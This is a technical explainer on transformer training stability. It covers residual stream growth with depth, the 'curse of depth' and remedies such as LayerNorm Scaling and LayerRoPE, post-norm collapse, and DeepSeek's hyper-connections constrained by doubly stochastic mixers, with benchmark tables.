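The gradient norm rose until about halfway through training and then declined, although it stayed above its initial level. By Defazio's account, it should have risen toward the end as the weights shrank. The team notes this contradiction but doesn't explain it. The logged norm covers all the parameters together, so a fall in some matrices could hide a rise in others.

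The loss spikes do not match the small-norm mechanism either. Most came in the first 40% of training, and especially in the first 20%, while the norm was rising or near its peak and the learning rate was still high. The weight decay was also at least ten times weaker than the settings that produced spikes for Li and colleagues. The K2-V2 team attributes such spikes to aggressive learning rates and to Adam's running averages lagging behind the gradients. The team trained through narrow spikes but returned to an earlier checkpoint after wide ones, because wide spikes had sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tests.

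## Why activations grow with depth in GPT-2 XL and later language models

Weight decay sets the size of a trained model's matrices, but it does not keep activations the same size from one layer to the next. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer pre-norm model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm of a token's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, or about eightfold over the whole model. Measurements on dozens of prompts in 2023 showed a nearly constant rate from layer 5 to layer 41, so the growth is exponential. Most other open models in the same comparison also had long stretches of exponential growth, although the norm shrank at some depths in a few of them.

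If each layer added an unrelated output of fixed size, the stream would still be about seven times longer after 48 layers, since $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$, but most of the growth would come early. The second layer would lengthen it by 41% and the last by 1%. For the growth rate to stay at 4.5% per layer, later layers have to add longer vectors than earlier ones.

How long a layer's output must be to lengthen the residual stream by 4.5% depends on its direction. An output perpendicular to the stream must be about 30% as long as the stream, because $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 0.30$, while one in the same direction as the stream must be only 4.5% as long. GPT-2 XL's outputs are too short for the perpendicular case, so they must point partly along the stream, which means its layers reinforce some of what is already there as well as adding new information.

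### Larger weights in later layers

LayerNorm gives every block an input of the same size, so if later blocks produce longer outputs, the cause must be either larger weights or the directions of the inputs. In attention, the weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the outputs, as measured by the Frobenius norm of the product of each head's value and output matrices.

The cause of growth in the MLPs' outputs is less clear. When the MLPs receive random vectors of normalized size, their outputs grow at the observed rate between layers 30 and 43, so the weights cause the growth at those depths. But none of the MLP's matrices grows this fast in norm. Part of the growth comes from the activation function, because the share of hidden units with a positive input rises steeply between layer 5 and about layer 20, even for random vectors. Random vectors are a crude substitute for real activations,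 since they activate about four times as many hidden units and produce much longer outputs.

All these norms include the learned gains, because the calculation multiplies each LayerNorm's gains into the matrices that follow it. Many training programs exempt gains from weight decay, so decay doesn't limit how much the gains can amplify a block's input. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) also names the gains as the likely source of the growing outputs.

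### Overwriting instead of erasing

The most likely explanation for the growth is that later blocks can outweigh old features more easily than they can erase them. To erase a feature with vector $v$, a later block has to add $-v$. But normalization removes the stream's length before the block reads it, so the block cannot directly match the size of $v$. Writing new features at a larger size is easier, because the next normalization then shrinks the old ones. At 4.5% growth per layer, a feature that no later block reinforces loses half of its share of the stream in about 16 layers.

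The first position in a text offers some indirect support. A token there can attend only to itself, so its residual stream does not depend on the rest of the text, and training can find fixed weights that cancel its contents. This is also the position where the norm departs from the exponential curve. It increases hugely in the early layers and then changes irregularly.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* quantifies how much a layer must write to overwrite the stream. If $L$ layers have each added an unrelated vector of length one, the stream's length is $\sqrt{L}$, and layer $L+1$ must write a vector of about that length to replace what is there. If every layer did this, the stream's length would grow by 41% per layer. In GPT-2 XL it grows by 4.5% per layer, which corresponds to much smaller revisions.

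### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, regard the same growth as a defect that wastes the later layers. Their argument starts from the Jacobian of a pre-norm block, $I + J_F J_{\mathrm{LN}}$, where $J_F$ belongs to attention or the MLP and $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ to the normalization layer in front. Because $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is inversely proportional to the stream's size $\sigma_\ell$, a growing stream brings the block closer to passing its input on unchanged. If activations and weights are independent and Gaussian, the Jacobian of the whole network has a norm of at most

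$$\prod_{\ell}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_\ell} + \frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2}\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the weights. When $\sigma_\ell$ grows exponentially, this product stays below a fixed limit at any depth, so additional layers change almost nothing.

This argument has a gap because treating $A$ and $B$ as constants assumes weights of the same size in every layer, and such weights do not produce exponential growth. The paper's recursion multiplies $\sigma^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer, which adds roughly 1/2 to $\sigma$, so the variance grows quadratically with depth. GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows exponentially because later blocks amplify more, and the same amplification enlarges $J_F$.

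A more useful quantity is the length of a layer's output relative to that of the stream it joins. If the outputs are unrelated and fixed in size, this ratio is only 15% at layer 48. If the stream grows steadily by 4.5% per layer, the ratio is the same at every depth, and as high as 30% if the outputs are perpendicular to the stream. This simple calculation suggests that late layers lose influence when their outputs don't grow as fast as the stream, and that faster growth would give them more influence.

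Whether layer outputs grow as fast as the activations in real models has to be measured, and Sun and colleagues' evidence on this is stronger. They computed the Jacobians of LLaMA2-7B's blocks and found them closer to the identity in deeper layers. They also removed one layer at a time from several models, without retraining, and tested each on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Removing an early layer severely lowered the score. In DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B, removing a layer after about the 18th usually made little difference. An earlier version of their paper reports the same for the last third of Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, and finds that more than half of LLaMA2-13B's layers can be removed individually with little effect.

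These tests remove one layer at a time, so they show that the output depends little on any single late layer, but not that a developer could delete half the model at once. By contrast, the late layers mattered most in BERT-Large, a post-norm model. BERT differs from the other models in many ways besides normalization, so Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter Llama-style models that differed only in where normalization was applied, and found the same contrast.

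Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained pre-norm models of equal width with 12 to 32 layers to measure how the problem changes with depth. They replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. In one table, all 12 layers of the shallowest model are useful, compared with 18 of 32 in the deepest. The text gives the shares as 75% and 53%, a gentler decline. The 32-layer model still performed best, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better) of 13.47, compared with 13.72 for the 12-layer model. But it needed 2.6 times as many parameters, so the "curse" could be described equally well as diminishing returns.

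### Keeping the stream small

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of each normalization layer in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so the normalized input in layer 16 is a quarter as large as in layer 1. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance of the last layer's output reached about 175 with ordinary pre-norm and about 25 with the scaling.

Smaller initial weights did not prevent the variance in the deep layers from rising sharply after about 2,000 steps. *SpanNorm* (2026) proves for a different architecture that stable training at large depth $L$ requires the variance of each block's output to be proportional to $1/L$, and recommends an initialization that satisfies this at the start of training.

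LayerNorm Scaling reduced perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 at 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 at one billion. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 20 billion tokens, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, a large difference at that scale. In a one-billion-parameter model, it also gave a lower loss than OLMo's old depth-dependent initialization (2.85 versus 2.96).

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) did not find the same benefit in longer runs. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, or about 235 tokens per parameter, compared with about three in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo run. The loss was 1.97 with LayerNorm Scaling and 1.96 without it. With the scaling, accuracy rose from 35% to 44% on synthetic reasoning tasks but fell from 14% to 11% on math word problems. The late layers did not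 become more useful either, as the model reached its final answers earlier in the network with the scaling than without it.

This could happen because LayerNorm Scaling shrinks the late outputs more than it shrinks the stream. If a block's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the 48th output is about 7% of the stream's length, compared with 15% for outputs of fixed size. These figures apply only before training, which can change the gains and weights. Such changes may explain why Kapl and colleagues found late layers doing less while Sun and colleagues, in their 130-million-parameter model, found them doing more.

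Kapl and colleagues made late layers more useful without changing the normalization, so pre-norm does not inevitably leave them idle. They started training with four layers and repeatedly inserted copies of four layers from the middle of the network until it reached full depth. The finished model was an ordinary pre-norm transformer with the same loss as one trained at full depth throughout. However, its accuracy on a test task kept rising up to the last layer, whereas accuracy in the model trained at full depth had leveled off by layer 18. On math word problems, the better of two methods of growing the network scored 19%, compared with 14% for the other model.

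Peri-Norm, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the stream from the other side. It normalizes what each block reads and also what it writes:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{LN}\big(F_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))\big).$$

OLMo 2 normalizes only the outputs. Peri-Norm fixes the size of each output except for the effect of learned gains. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined these gains in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, which both use Peri-Norm, and found that the gains on the MLP outputs rose almost steadily with depth. Normalization had evened out the outputs, but training had made the later ones larger again through the gains.

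In an ordinary residual stream, each block receives the sum of all earlier outputs, each with a weight of one. If the outputs all point the same way, the length of this sum grows in proportion to the number of layers. Attention Residuals, which the Kimi team published in 2026, replaces the sum with a learned combination of the earlier outputs, whose length stays bounded. For example, if the weights are positive and sum to one, as in ordinary attention, the combination can't be longer than the longest output in it. Other designs split the stream into several parallel streams and constrain how they mix.

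### LayerRoPE and a longer stream

Srivastava and Kanan argue the opposite, that a growing residual stream can be useful as long as each block adjusts what it reads and writes according to its depth. Their first evidence comes from the normalization gains of 16 trained models from nine families. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains in front of the MLPs grow with depth, and about 99% of their entries follow nearly the same curve. The remaining 1% deviate strongly and account for most of the change in the gain vector's direction. In a two-dimensional projection of all the layers' gain vectors, successive layers form an arc of about 143°.

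They interpret this pattern as a code for depth, because the length and direction of the gain vector identify the layer. The pattern is common, but the MLP gains of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B do not follow it clearly, and neither do the attention gains of most models. An observer can read the layer number from a gain vector, but this does not show that the model uses the layer number as information. Each gain is a constant that acts on one block's input or output. Gains that grow with depth may simply be how later blocks come to write more into a stream whose norm has grown, as in the explanation of overwriting.

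Their method, LayerRoPE, builds the pattern into the model. The name comes from RoPE, the common method of marking a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. LayerRoPE applies gains at four places in each layer, namely the inputs and outputs of attention and of the MLP. At each place, all layers share one gain vector $\gamma$, and layer $\ell$ (counting from zero) uses

$$\gamma_\ell = e^{\alpha}\,(\ell+1)^{\beta}\,R_\ell\,\gamma.$$

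Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $R_\ell$ rotates pairs of entries by an angle that also depends on the layer. In the language models in the main comparison, $\beta$ started at −0.5 everywhere. Without the rotation, this starting value scales the inputs in the same way as LayerNorm Scaling.

The main comparison trained Llama-style models with 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 80 tokens per parameter. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the learning rate separately for every method up to 554 million parameters, then extrapolated it to the largest size. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss throughout. They estimate that it reaches pre-norm's loss at 1.3 billion parameters with 3.4 times less compute. This estimate interpolates between two model sizes they trained, so it does not depend on guessing how larger models would behave. At 6.7 billion parameters, they could afford only one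 shared learning rate and 11.7 billion tokens:

| Design | Loss at 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Post-norm | 7.172 (failed to converge) |
| Pre-norm | 2.545 |
| Peri-Norm | 2.514 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 2.464 |
| LayerRoPE | 2.377 |

LayerNorm Scaling beats pre-norm here too, which supports Sun and colleagues' result for short runs.

Next, Srivastava and Kanan varied the depth from 48 to 512 layers. Peri-Norm and LayerNorm Scaling, the two designs meant to limit the residual stream's growth, got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers but was worse at 512. LayerRoPE improved almost steadily up to 512 layers and had the lowest loss at every depth, even after the researchers tuned each method's learning rate at each depth. DeepNet, an older post-norm design for very deep transformers, also improved at every depth but remained well behind. These models were only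 128 units wide, so the deepest had four times as many layers as units per layer. OLMo 2 7B has 128 times as many units as layers, so the experiment is a demanding test of depth but provides little evidence about models of ordinary proportions.

With LayerRoPE, the residual stream reached a larger norm than in the designs it outperformed. At 1.3 billion parameters, its final variance was four times that of pre-norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. Adding LayerRoPE to a Peri-Norm model raised the variance 94-fold. During training, the $\beta$ values for inputs stayed negative while those for outputs turned positive, so later blocks received smaller inputs and produced larger outputs. The output multiplier grew by a factor of 6 to 25 from the first layer to the last.

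### Separating size from reading and writing

Normalization cancels any change that scales the embeddings and every block's output equally, so a larger residual stream norm is not an advantage in itself. The raw norm of an activation therefore means little, which also matters for tools that inspect activations. Only the size of a block's output relative to the stream and the relative sizes of the inputs to different blocks can affect the result.

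Sun and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to separating these. They put the factor $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ at different points in a 130-million-parameter model:

| Position of the factor | What it shrinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 26.73 |
| Before normalization | Nothing, because normalization cancels it | 26.97 |
| After normalization | What each block reads | 25.76 |
| After attention and the MLP | What each block writes | 26.53 |
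| After the addition | The whole stream | 1,358 (diverged) |

The factor before normalization should have almost no effect, so the difference of 0.24 is a rough measure of the noise. Shrinking the inputs improved perplexity by 0.97, while shrinking the outputs improved it by only 0.20, which is within the noise. If a large stream were the only problem, shrinking the outputs should have helped more, because the outputs make the stream grow.

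Shrinking the whole stream performed very badly because the factor accumulates across layers. After 12 layers, the original token embedding is scaled down to about 1/22,000 of its size. Applying the factor after normalization instead changes what each block computes. In layer 16, queries and keys both shrink to a quarter of their size, so the attention logits fall to a sixteenth unless the weights compensate. The experiment therefore favors shrinking the inputs to each block, but it does not show which effect on the block helps. The best position may also depend on the task. In a small vision transformer, shrinking the outputs raised accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8%, while shrinking the inputs lowered it to 66.4%.

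The learned gains complicate the case for shrinking inputs. LayerNorm Scaling prescribes a factor of 0.20 for the last layer of a 24-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter model. When Srivastava and Kanan included the learned gains, the scale of attention's input never fell below about 0.75 of its value in the first layer, so training had undone most of the scaling. In the ordinary pre-norm model, however, the gains on the inputs had doubled by the last layer.

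LayerRoPE provides the clearest evidence against treating activation size as the problem, because it lowers the loss while giving the residual stream a larger norm. But it changes several things at once. On a Peri-Norm model with 134 million parameters, the full method lowered the loss by 0.047, compared with 0.037 for the depth-dependent scale alone and 0.019 for the rotation alone. Learning a separate gain vector for each layer added nothing. The scale makes inputs smaller and outputs larger, and these tests turned both changes on or off together. Testing each change separately would show whether the larger outputs help or merely do no harm.

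Muhtar and colleagues approached the question from the other side by looking for common training choices that reduce variance. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and different amounts of weight decay. Stronger decay reduced the last layer's variance every time, but perplexity and the share of useful layers improved only up to a point:

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Share of useful layers |
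|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 81% |
| 1 | 15.55 | 69% |
| 3 | 773 | 63% |

Longer training texts had a similar effect. At equal compute, perplexity fell from 18.51 with 256-token texts to 14.51 with 2,048-token texts, then rose to 16.30 with 8,192-token texts, although the variance kept falling. Low variance alone therefore does not make a model good. Muhtar and colleagues describe the extreme settings as over-dampening.

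They attribute the improvements at moderate settings to sparsity, meaning fewer effective connections between parts of the network. Mixture-of-experts models had three to six times less variance than dense models with the same number of active parameters, and they also had more useful layers and lower perplexity. But the lower variance may not have caused these improvements, because each change also has other effects. Weight decay raises the relative update, longer texts provide more context to predict from, and mixture-of-experts models have several times more parameters in total.

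LayerRoPE's factor of 3.4 may overstate what a developer would save with a modern training recipe. Srivastava and Kanan trained the models in their main comparison without weight decay on 256-token texts, and Muhtar and colleagues found that both choices make pre-norm models worse and their streams more variable. In another experiment, Srivastava and Kanan added LayerRoPE to Parcae, a model that runs the same group of layers several times, using 2,048-token texts and an established recipe with Muon and AdamW. At 770 million parameters, perplexity fell from 12.49 to 12.09, a reduction in loss of about 0.03, which is a smaller improvement than in the main comparison.

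Parcae also provides an extreme example of growth. With LayerRoPE, the vectors leaving the repeated layers reached a length of about $10^9$, a million times their length without it. Even so, for most of training, the vectors were less similar from token to token than without LayerRoPE, and the model predicted text better.

### When normalization resets the stream

Post-norm prevents the stream from growing across layers by normalizing after every addition. Yet deep post-norm models are the most likely to fail, which suggests that growth is not the main defect. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure in two stages.

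The first stage is a drift toward rank collapse at initialization, as attention's averaging makes the tokens more alike. Post-norm resets the stream to the same length, so the average has the same weight relative to the stream in every layer. In pre-norm, the stream grows, so the squared size of the averages relative to the stream falls in proportion to $1/\ell$. This growth helps preserve the differences between tokens. Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging causes the increase in similarity by subtracting the averaging part from the attention matrix, and most of the increase disappeared.

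During training, a second mechanism can make the collapse hard to reverse. Once the tokens are nearly identical, further updates lengthen the vector $y$ that enters each normalization layer. Going backward through one addition and its normalization then multiplies the gradient's length by at most

$$c = \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|y\|},$$

where $d$ is the width and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the block and its skip connection together change the gradient. A 48-layer model has 96 such steps. If $c$ were 0.8 at each one, less than a two-billionth of the gradient would reach the bottom, too little to make the tokens different again.

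The same factor $\sqrt{d}/\|y\|$ appears in pre-norm, but only in the gradient that passes through attention or the MLP, which is the term that shrinks in Sun and colleagues' argument. A longer vector can therefore reduce a late block's influence in pre-norm, while in post-norm it can cut off the gradient to all the layers below.

Wang and colleagues tracked this in 48-layer models with about 180 million parameters. A post-norm model with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 trained for 40,000 steps without collapsing, but one with a peak of 0.0008 collapsed around step 2,644. Within about ten steps, the gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in the later layers changed much less. $\alpha$ rose at the same time, which should have helped, but in most layers the effect of the longer vectors was greater.

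In similar runs at higher learning rates, the loss then stayed near that of a model that ignores the text and predicts each token according to its overall frequency. Wang and colleagues proved that a fully collapsed model cannot get below this loss, and that the weight gradients in its collapsed layers vanish once it reaches it. They do not explain why the collapse begins at one particular step.

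## DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter run with unstable residual connections

Hyper-connections replace the fixed skip connection of an ordinary transformer with a learnable one. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance replaced the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. When DeepSeek used the method in a 27-billion-parameter model, the loss surged partway through training.

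The first layer receives four copies of a token's embedding. Each layer (attention and the MLP count separately here) reads a weighted sum of the streams, computes its output as usual, and adds that output to each stream with a separate weight. A small matrix, the mixer, also blends the streams with each other:

$$X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + b_l\,F_l(a_l X_l).$$

$X_l$ has one row per stream, $a_l$ holds the four read weights, $b_l$ holds the four write weights, and $H_l$ is the 4-by-4 mixer. $a_l$, $b_l$ and $H_l$ each have a static part, which is the same for every token, and a dynamic part, which the model computes from the token's current streams. After the last layer, the model sums the streams and predicts the next token as usual.

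Hyper-connections add only about 0.03% more parameters to a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Zhu and colleagues trained models of this size on 500 billion tokens, and using four streams lowered the validation loss from 2.811 to 2.781. A version with learnable weights but only one stream scored 2.819, so the benefit depends on having several streams. At 7 billion parameters, hyper-connections lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model had frequent loss spikes, while the model with hyper-connections had none.

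### Why an identity start does not protect the product

Zhu and colleagues initialize the dynamic parts to zero, the static part of every mixer to the identity matrix, and all write weights to one. Each layer initially reads a single stream, and successive layers rotate through the four streams. At initialization, all four streams therefore hold the same vector, and the model computes exactly what a pre-norm transformer would.

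In a pre-norm transformer, the skip path's term in the network's Jacobian stays the identity however long training lasts. With hyper-connections, this term is the product of all the mixers,

$$M = H_{L-1} \cdots H_1 H_0,$$

which is the identity only as long as the mixers are. A model with 30 attention layers and 30 MLPs has 60 mixers. If every row of every mixer sums to 1.01, the rows of the product sum to $1.01^{60} \approx 1.8$. If they sum to 1.143, the product's rows sum to about 3,000. Each mixer can stay fairly close to the identity while the product moves very far from it.

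An ordinary optimizer step does not keep the row sums at one. Weight decay would not help either, because it pulls the mixer toward zero, which would erase the streams. Zhu and colleagues therefore exempted the static parts from decay.

### The surge near step 12,000

DeepSeek's model was a mixture-of-experts transformer with 30 blocks, four residual streams and about 4.1 billion parameters active for each token. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained it on 262 billion tokens over 50,000 steps. Near step 12,000, the loss with hyper-connections rose unexpectedly relative to a run that used a repaired version of them, and the gradient norm became unstable at the same time.

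They traced the problem to the product of the mixers by measuring its gain in both directions:

$$G_{\text{forward}} = \max_i \Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\Big|, \qquad G_{\text{backward}} = \max_j \Big|\sum_i M_{ij}\Big|.$$

If all streams hold the same vector, output stream $i$ is that vector multiplied by the sum of row $i$ of the product $M$. Gradients pass through the transpose of $M$, so the backward gain uses column sums. An ordinary skip connection has a gain of one in both directions. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the gain peaked near 3,000.

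A large residual stream does little harm in itself, but a mixer amplifies only the layer outputs already in the streams. With a gain of 3,000, an early layer's output can outweigh a late layer's by that factor, and its gradients can be thousands of times larger. AdamW compensates for a steady difference in gradient size, so sudden changes in the gain are probably more dangerous than a gain that stays high.

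The link between the gain and the surge is a correlation in one run, and the gains come from a single text sequence. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that training frequently became unstable with many layers of hyper-connections, but gives no figures. Depth alone doesn't explain the instability, since ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model had 64 mixers, slightly more than DeepSeek's, and trained without a spike.

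### Doubly stochastic mixers

Xie and colleagues' fix, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every mixer to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to one. The constraint applies only to the small mixers, not to the model's large weight matrices.

Correct row and column sums would not be enough without the ban on negative entries. Take

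$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mixing matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) sends (1, −1) to (3, −3), yet both its gains are one because its rows and columns all sum to one. Applying sixty such matrices in sequence would multiply the difference between the two streams by $3^{60}$, and both gains would still be one.

With nonnegative entries, each output is a weighted average of the inputs, and the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. For any vector $x$,

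$$\|Hx\|^2 = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j H_{ij}x_j\Big)^2 \le \sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}x_j^2 = \sum_j x_j^2 \sum_i H_{ij} = \|x\|^2.$$

The inequality uses the row sums and the last step uses the column sums. A doubly stochastic matrix therefore never lengthens a vector, so its spectral norm is at most one. The norm is exactly one because the matrix leaves a vector with equal entries unchanged.

The product of two doubly stochastic matrices $A$ and $B$ is also doubly stochastic. Its entries are nonnegative because those of $A$ and $B$ are. Its rows sum to one because $AB\mathbf{1} = A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, and multiplying by $\mathbf{1}^\top$ on the left shows the same for its columns. A product of 60 mixers is therefore doubly stochastic too, so it has the same bound on amplification as a single mixer.

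### The Sinkhorn-Knopp projection

The model still has to produce such matrices from unrestricted learned numbers. It first takes the exponential of each entry, which makes them all positive. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. Suppose the exponentials are 4 and 1 in the first row and 2 and 3 in the second. The first two rounds give

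$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.727 & 0.273 \\ 0.308 & 0.692 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.713 & 0.287 \\ 0.293 & 0.707 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each round normalizes the rows last, so they sum to exactly one. The column sums are off by 3.5% after the first round and by 0.6% after the second. In the limit, the diagonal entries are 0.71 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.29.

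Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, which leaves small errors in the column sums. Across the 27-billion-parameter model, these errors compound to a backward gain of up to about 1.6. An average error of 0.8% per mixer would produce that gain over 60 mixers.

*The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, 2026) explains why 20 rounds can be too few. Close to the limit, each round multiplies the remaining error by the square of the mixer's second singular value. In the example, that value is 0.42, so each round leaves about 18% of the error. For a mixer with 0.99 on the diagonal, the value is 0.98, so 20 rounds still leave about 45%. The projection converges most slowly for mixers close to the identity, though these may also start with smaller errors.

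### Benchmarks and cost

With mHC, the surge disappeared, the gradient norm stayed about as steady as in the ordinary model, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. The table gives benchmark scores in percent for the three 27-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Ordinary | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
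| GSM8K (math word problems) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The unstable run produced a better model than the ordinary one on every benchmark. On average, hyper-connections added 3.6 points and mHC another 0.9, so most of the improvement came from hyper-connections alone. The extra 0.9 points can't be attributed only to the constraint on the mixers, because mHC also makes the read and write weights positive and computes them differently. The stronger argument for mHC is that a larger or longer run might not recover from such a surge.

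Using four streams adds little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. For each token, an ordinary skip connection reads and writes about three vectors of the model's width per layer, while a direct implementation of hyper-connections reads and writes about 34. Xie and colleagues reduced the extra training time to 6.7% by merging operations, recomputing some activations during the backward pass, and overlapping communication with computation. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, measured 7% to 27% with their own efficient implementation.

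### Use in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek later used mHC in its released models. According to NVIDIA (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro appeared on Hugging Face on April 23, 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion. Both have four streams and use 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds, and DeepSeek trained each on more than 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has 122 mixers in 61 blocks and V4-Flash has 86 in 43 blocks, compared with 60 mixers in the experimental model.

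The loss still spiked during training. The developers traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. Two other measures worked: choosing the experts with slightly older weights than those used for the rest of the computation, and clipping extreme values inside the MLPs. mHC limits amplification along the skip path, but it cannot stop a block from writing an extreme output into the streams.

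### The mean and the differences

A doubly stochastic mixer preserves the streams' average but can shrink their differences. If two streams with values 5 and 1 pass through the limit matrix from the earlier example, they come out as about 3.84 and 2.16. Their mean is still 3, but their difference has fallen from 4 to about 1.68, which is 0.42 times its original size.

Li and colleagues proved that this holds in general. The mean behaves exactly like the stream of an ordinary residual network, with a gain of one in both directions. The mixer multiplies the differences by at most its second singular value. With four streams, that value is at most one minus four times the mixer's smallest entry. If every entry is at least 0.02, each mixer removes at least 8% of the differences, so less than a tenth of them remains after 30 mixers.

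The differences between streams therefore carry information mainly from recent layers, and this information fades with depth. This explains why the products of many mixers in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model were nearly uniform, with all entries between about 0.17 and 0.35. What early layers write reaches late layers almost entirely through the mean across the streams, which a single stream could also carry.

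### Near-identity mixing in trained models

A model can keep the differences between its streams by mixing them very little. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured the mixers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on web text. On average, a stream takes about 9% of its carried-over value from the other streams in the first 22 blocks, and about 2% in the remaining 21.

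They then replaced mixers with the identity, without retraining. Doing this in the last 21 blocks raised perplexity by only 1.9% and left the average score on six benchmarks unchanged, while doing it in the first 22 raised perplexity by 41%. When they instead replaced each early mixer with its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by just 0.2%, which suggests that this model depends on its early mixers but gains little from computing them separately for each token.

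The read and write weights use more of the design's freedom. A typical layer reads from and writes to about two of the four streams, and the preferred streams change with depth. Keeping only the two largest write weights for each token reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 96% to 58%.

Researchers disagree about why the mixers stay near the identity. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found the same pattern in a 0.75-billion-parameter model with mHC and with two of its variants. They suggest that the mixers stay near the identity because doubly stochastic mixing erases differences the model needs.

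The other explanation is that the mixers stay close to their initial values. *cmHC* (2026) examines a variant that builds each mixer as a weighted average of the 24 permutation matrices, which only reorder the four streams. A softmax sets the weights, and the identity starts with about 99% of the total. This nearly saturates the softmax, so the other permutations receive very small gradients. When the researchers started the mixers near a different permutation, they stayed near that one.

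This rules out a special bias toward the identity, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because every permutation preserves the differences. Li and colleagues' theory supports the second explanation. A Sinkhorn-Knopp mixer trained by gradient descent with very small steps moves away from a permutation only slowly, whatever the loss function.

### Other constraints, and no mixing at all

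Liu and colleagues' alternative allows negative entries but limits the spectral norm directly. They write each mixer as

$$H = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + D,$$

where the rows and columns of $D$ sum to zero and no singular value of $D$ exceeds one. The first term preserves the mean, and $D$ handles the differences. The model learns $D$'s singular values and directions separately, so it can keep some differences and shrink others. The spectral norm of $H$ is exactly one, products keep the property, and the method needs no Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds.

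With three streams, for example, this permits

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which combines all three streams and preserves the length of every vector. Among doubly stochastic matrices, only permutations preserve every length. Liu and colleagues report that their mixers moved well away from the identity, and that their models scored higher than those with doubly stochastic mixers while still training stably.

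*cmHC* keeps the doubly stochastic constraint and forces some mixing between streams by averaging mixers with the uniform matrix. Too much mixing makes the streams alike, and giving the uniform matrix a weight of just 4% in each of 60 mixers would leave at most 9% of the differences between streams. The method therefore adds the uniform matrix only in the early layers, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash also does most of its mixing. The researchers report lower training loss in models of up to 300 billion parameters.

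Zhang and colleagues tested whether models need mixing at all. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, changing only the mixers in the three versions with four streams:

| Design | Loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skip connection | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Four streams, unconstrained mixers | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Four streams, doubly stochastic mixers (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
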